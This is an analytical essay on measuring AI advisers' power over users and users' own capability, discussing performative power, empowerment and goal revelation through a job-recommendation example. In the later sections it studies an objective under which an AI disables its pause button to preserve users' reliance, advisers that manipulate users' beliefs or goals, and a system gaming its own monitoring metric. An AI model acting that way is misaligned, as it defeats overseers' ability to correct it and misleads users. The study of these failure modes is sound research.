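With two firms offering perfect substitutes, performative power can fall to zero. The result assumes that people always go to whichever firm offers them more and that neither firm will adopt a rule that loses money. At equilibrium, each firm already demands as little as it can without losing money. If one demanded more, everyone would switch to the other, and nobody's behaviour would change.

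An adviser's users may not leave so readily. The result assumes that people can see which firm treats them better, but participants in experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues could barely tell whether their conversation partner was making false claims. If users cannot compare the quality of advice, a second adviser may only split them between the two. Hardt and colleagues also consider this case. When people choose among C firms at random, each firm has 1/C of a monopoly's power. With two advisers and q = 0.9, each scores about 0.34 instead of 0.675. If the firms collude, their combined power again equals the monopoly's. The same would happen if both advisers ran on one language model and its developer changed what it recommends.

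*Performative Prediction* (2023), a survey of this field, concludes that large performative power requires both strong control over a platform's own users and a large share of the market. An adviser that has a follow rate of 0.9 but serves only a tenth of job seekers scores 0.0675 over all job seekers.

A second adviser helps more if the user consults both. Suppose the user follows a recommendation with probability 0.9 when the advisers agree and picks at random when they disagree, and both currently recommend A. If one adviser switches to B, it can make the user pick at random but cannot steer them to B. Its performative power for that switch is 0.675, down from 0.9 for a sole adviser. Its empowerment falls much further, from 1.50 bits to 0.38. Performative power is almost as high for a veto as for control because both change what the user does.

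### Channels in both directions

Empowerment can also describe the relationship between two agents. *Empowerment As Replacement for the Three Laws of Robotics* (Salge and Polani, 2017) proposes using it to give robots something like Isaac Asimov's fictional laws, including protection of a human partner and responsiveness to that person's actions, without requiring the robots to understand human language. *Transfer empowerment* is the capacity of the channel from one agent's actions to the other agent.

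The capacity from adviser to user is the quantity we have already calculated, 1.50 bits at q = 0.9. The capacity from user to adviser measures how far the user's statements can change the recommendation. It is 2 bits if the user can name any of the four jobs as their favourite and the adviser always recommends it, and zero if the adviser recommends D whatever the user says.

The return channel therefore distinguishes an adviser that responds to its user from one that earns a commission on D, even when the user trusts both completely. But an honest expert who recommends A to everyone because A is the best job for everyone also scores zero. An adviser that followed a fixed pattern to recommend a different job from the one the user asked for would score the full 2 bits.

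### What users could do and what they would do

A designer can also measure the user's own power. If we treat the choice of job as the user's action, their empowerment is 2 bits even if they always follow the adviser's recommendations, because they could still take any of the four jobs.

Heitzig and Potham (2026), in *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI*, propose a score that can fall when people stop using their freedom. For each goal g that a person might have, they ask how likely the person would be to achieve it if they were pursuing it:

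C(s, g) = 1 if the goal already holds in state s; otherwise γ × the expected value of C(s′, g)

If the interaction ends without reaching the goal, C is 0. Otherwise it is the probability of reaching the goal, discounted for delay. The calculation uses a model of how the person really behaves, including their mistakes and habits, together with the AI's actual policy. The person's power is then

I(s) = log₂ Σ C(s, g)^ζ

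The sum runs over all the goals the person might have. Heitzig and Potham derive this form from a list of conditions. One is that adding an unreachable goal should not change the score. Another is that being able to choose between two certain outcomes should count for more than being able to choose between two coin tosses, which requires ζ to be greater than 1. They recommend 2. Someone who can reliably achieve any one of k goals has log₂ k bits of power.

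One of their example models of human behaviour mixes habit with imperfect deliberation, and a habit of taking advice fits it well. Suppose each of four possible goals is met by exactly one of the four jobs. The table covers two users. One knows which job they want and takes it whenever they are not following the adviser. The other knows what they want from a job but not which offer provides it, and picks at random without advice, like the original blind follower. The table uses ζ = 2 and no discounting.

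| Follow rate q | User's empowerment (bits) | Capability: knows the right job, adviser always recommends D | Capability: needs help, adviser finds the right job | Capability: needs help, adviser always recommends D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 | 2.00 | −2.00 | −2.00 |
| 0.5 | 2 | 0.81 | 0.64 | −1.19 |
| 0.9 | 2 | 0.04 | 1.78 | −0.22 |
| 1 | 2 | 0 | 2.00 | 0 |

Trust can raise or lower a user's capability. A well-informed user who follows a corrupt adviser 90% of the time loses almost all of their capability, because if they wanted A, B or C, they would get it only one time in ten. A user who needs help gains almost 4 bits by following an adviser that finds the right job. None of the AI-side measures distinguishes these cases, since the adviser could obtain any job in both.

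The last column shows a weakness. For a user who needs help, a corrupt adviser appears to raise power from −2 bits to 0, although the user gets the right job a quarter of the time, averaged over the four goals, with or without the adviser. This happens because the preference for reliability gives a certainty of getting D a higher score than a one-in-four chance at each job. With ζ = 1, which the conditions rule out, the score would be 0 at every follow rate.

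### An AI that tries to preserve people's power

Heitzig and Potham intend their score as an objective for an AI, as well as a way to describe its users. They combine people's scores, giving most weight to those with the least power. When the weighting parameter ξ is 2, reducing one person's power from 1 bit to 0 outweighs any gain to three others who started with 1 bit each. Performative power, by contrast, is an average, so complete control over one user in ten can score the same as slight influence over everybody.

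The objective gives an AI a reason to ask before it acts. In one example, a person wants the AI to do either A or B but gives the wrong answer 10% of the time, and the discount factor γ is 0.99. If the AI obeys immediately, the person's discounted chance of getting what they want is 0.89. If it asks for confirmation once, and starts again when the answers differ, the chance is 0.96. Asking for confirmation a second time lowers the chance slightly because of the delay. An AI that maximized the person's empowerment would have no reason to ask, because channel capacity doesn't account for the person's mistakes.

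Reliance creates a harder problem, because the score counts everything the AI helps the user achieve as the user's own power. In another example, an AI's help raises a person's power from 90 bits to 100. The AI leaves its pause button working only if it expects the person to press it on fewer than about one in eleven opportunities, and it usually disables a button that would destroy it. The more the person depends on the AI, the less likely it is to let itself be paused. An adviser with this objective could therefore protect its own position because losing it would reduce its users' power.

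Heitzig and Potham suggest making the AI assume that it might break down or become corrupted. Suppose the user who needs help has a follow rate of 0.9, and there is a 10% chance that the adviser will be gone when the user chooses. The user's capability falls from 1.78 bits to 1.56. If the adviser had taught the user to recognize the right job themselves, their capability would stay at 2 bits. The assumption therefore rewards teaching over dependence, but only in proportion to the probability the AI assigns to its own failure.

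The score also depends on the AI's model of the user. *Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power* (2025), an earlier paper on this kind of objective, warns that training could produce "convenient" but inaccurate models, particularly of how people behave. If an adviser that always recommends D wrongly assumes that its well-informed users ignore it, it will credit them with 2 bits when their true score may be 0. Both papers acknowledge that an AI with this objective might manipulate people's beliefs, for example by misleading them about how others will behave if the false belief helped them cooperate. Heitzig and Potham propose a penalty on the gap between those beliefs and the AI's own model of how people behave.

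*Be Considerate* proposes adding the future values of other agents to the AI's objective. Suppose the adviser gets a reward of 1 if the user takes D, the user gets 1 from A, and the adviser multiplies the user's expected value by a weight w. The adviser will recommend A whenever w is above 1, at any follow rate above 0. An honest adviser would recommend A at any weight. This improves on AUP, under which honest and corrupt advisers stop giving advice at the same penalty threshold. However, the adviser has to know what the user values. If it considers all four jobs equally likely to be the one the user wants, it estimates the user's value at 0.25 whatever it recommends, so the extra term has no effect.

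### Goal revelation

Ruiz-Serra, Gavenčiak and Heitzig (2026), in *Goal Revelation as a Bridge Between Information-Theoretic Empowerment and Capability-Based Human Power*, work out how a person's capability relates to their empowerment. They connect the two through *goal revelation*, the amount of information that the course of events carries about which goal the person was pursuing. Their main theorem is a chain of bounds:

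B(s) ≤ I(G; ξ) ≤ I(A → ξ) ≤ empowerment

G is the person's goal, A is their sequence of actions, and ξ is the resulting sequence of states. B(s), calculated from Heitzig and Potham's capability score, is a minimum for goal revelation, I(G; ξ). This minimum exists because, if people usually get what they pursue, an observer can usually guess their goal from the outcome. Goal revelation cannot exceed I(A → ξ), the information that people's actual actions carry into events, because a goal affects the world only through actions. That information cannot exceed empowerment, which is the most that any way of acting could carry.

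For the user who needs help and gets the right job 92.5% of the time, the minimum is 1.18 bits, goal revelation is 1.50 bits and empowerment is 2 bits. The theorem doesn't hold in reverse, so a high value further up the chain doesn't guarantee any level of capability.

Ruiz-Serra and colleagues illustrate this with a person who wants to enter one of four rooms and has three steps to do it. A robot can offer either of two interfaces. With the toggle board, the doors stay shut, and at each step the person can flip one of seven switches or wait. This allows 8 × 8 × 8, or 512, different histories, so their empowerment is 9 bits. With the other interface, the switches are frozen and the doors work. The person can enter any of the four rooms at any of the three steps, or stay where they are, which makes 13 histories and 3.70 bits. A robot that maximized the person's empowerment would choose the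 toggle board, which doesn't let them enter any of the rooms. A chatbot that let users adjust its tone, layout and level of detail but always recommended D would have much the same effect.

Goal revelation would give the right choice here, since it is 0 bits with the toggle board and 2 bits with the working doors, but it fails with a scrambled interface. Suppose a person has two possible goals and succeeds 90% of the time, and then somebody rewires the controls so that pursuing either goal produces the other. The person's chance of success falls from 90% to zero, but goal revelation stays at 0.9 bits because an observer who knows the wiring can still work out what the person wanted. The adviser that always recommends a different job from the one requested is also a scrambled interface. With a fully trusting user, goal revelation is 2 bits even though the user never gets the job they wanted.

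The measures also disagree in less contrived environments, without useless switches or scrambled controls. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues generated 1,000 random environments with 50 states each and compared which state each measure ranked highest. Empowerment and goal revelation agreed in 57.8% of environments, and goal revelation and the minimum based on capability agreed in 41.8%.

Their paper also offers a way to monitor a deployed system from its logs. If users' goals are evenly spread, goal revelation is at least

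p log₂(p/c) + (1 − p) log₂((1 − p)/(1 − c))

Here, p is the proportion of users who get what they were pursuing, and c is the proportion who would do so by chance, which is 0.25 in the four-option example. If 92.5% of users get the job they wanted, the result is 1.50 bits. If the adviser always recommends D to well-informed users with a follow rate of 0.9, only 32.5% get the job they wanted, and the result is 0.02 bits. A company could monitor this figure without modelling what users would do in imaginary situations, although it would have to know what each user wanted. It should also monitor p, because the formula gives 0.42 bits if nobody gets what they want. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues add that the figure should not be used to train the system, because a system rewarded on its own measurement would corrupt that measurement.

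### Reporting the AI's power and the user's together

An auditor could publish one number for the AI's power and another for the user's. The table shows both numbers for five arrangements. In the rows with a trusting user, q is 1.

| Arrangement | AI's empowerment over the job (bits) | User's empowerment (bits) | User's capability (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|
| The user takes the job they want, whatever the adviser recommends | 0 | 2 | 2 |
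| The user follows every recommendation, and the adviser recommends the job they want | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| The user follows every recommendation, and the adviser always recommends D | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| The AI accepts whichever job the user names | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| The AI always accepts D, whatever the user says | 2 | 0 | 0 |

Whether two numbers are enough depends on how the auditor measures the user's power. An auditor who uses empowerment can distinguish a corrupt adviser from an AI that overrides the user, because the adviser's user could still refuse, but helpful and corrupt advisers get the same scores. An auditor who uses capability can distinguish helpful advice from harmful reliance, but not a user who never refuses from one who can't refuse.

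Reporting all three numbers distinguishes every arrangement except the trusted, helpful adviser and the AI that accepts jobs on the user's orders. These two score the same because both currently give users what they want. An auditor could tell them apart by also calculating the user's empowerment under the worst policy the AI could adopt. This is 2 bits with the adviser, whose users would keep their empowerment even if it recommended D to everyone, and 0 with the other AI, which could accept D for everyone.

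This does not contradict the identical-model argument, because the auditor has added information by deciding which actions belong to the person. That decision is easy when a user picks a job but harder when a person approves something without noticing what is in it, as with the AI-written cancellation letters.

A report about one user also omits the effects on other people. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues cite a 2026 preprint, *When Assisting One Disempowers Another*, in which an assistant that maximized one person's empowerment reduced a bystander's in 27% to 56% of randomly generated environments. An adviser that helped its user win a job could likewise reduce what other applicants can achieve, without changing any number in the table.

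### Advice that changes what the user wants

All of these human-side scores take the person's goals as given. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues assume that the goal is fixed before the measured interaction begins and does not change during it. Heitzig and Potham allow goals to change, but they deliberately do not try to determine which goal a person has, because goals are hard to identify. Their score adds up what the person could achieve under every possible goal, so replacing one goal with another leaves the total unchanged.

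Suppose an adviser can persuade the user to want any of the four jobs, and the user then takes the job they want without further help. The adviser has 2 bits of empowerment over the outcome. The user also has 2 bits of empowerment and 2 bits of capability, because they would get whichever job they wanted. The scores are the same for the trusted adviser that helps users find the job they already wanted. They also stay the same if the adviser uses its influence to make everyone want D.

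The monitoring formula fails in a similar way. If the company records what users want after they have talked to the adviser, every user wants D and gets it, and the formula returns 2 bits. The true goal revelation is zero, because watching what users do cannot improve a guess about a goal they all share. The theorem no longer applies, since it requires goals to be evenly spread, but the company could not tell this from the success rate.

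Recording users' goals before the conversation would catch this adviser. Only the users who had wanted D from the start would count as successful, and capability would fall to 0 bits. But many conversations change people's goals for good reasons. If a user wants job A and the adviser truthfully tells them that it is a fraud, they will probably take another job, and a measure based on their original goal will count that as a failure.

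Describing goals more generally solves part of the problem. If the user's goal is to have a secure, well-paid job, the warning about A helps them achieve it, while persuading them to take a worse job does not. But an adviser can also change how much someone cares about pay or security, and an auditor would then have to judge that change against an even more general goal.

Learning people's goals can make things worse, because an AI rewarded for the resulting score could raise it by persuading people to want what they were going to get anyway. Heitzig and Potham suggest that a future version could weight each goal by how likely the person is to have it, and update the weights from experience. For the well-informed user with a follow rate of 0.9 whose adviser always recommends D, the average of C² over the four goals is 0.26 with equal weights. If the adviser persuades the user to want D and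 the weights shift to D, the average rises to 1.
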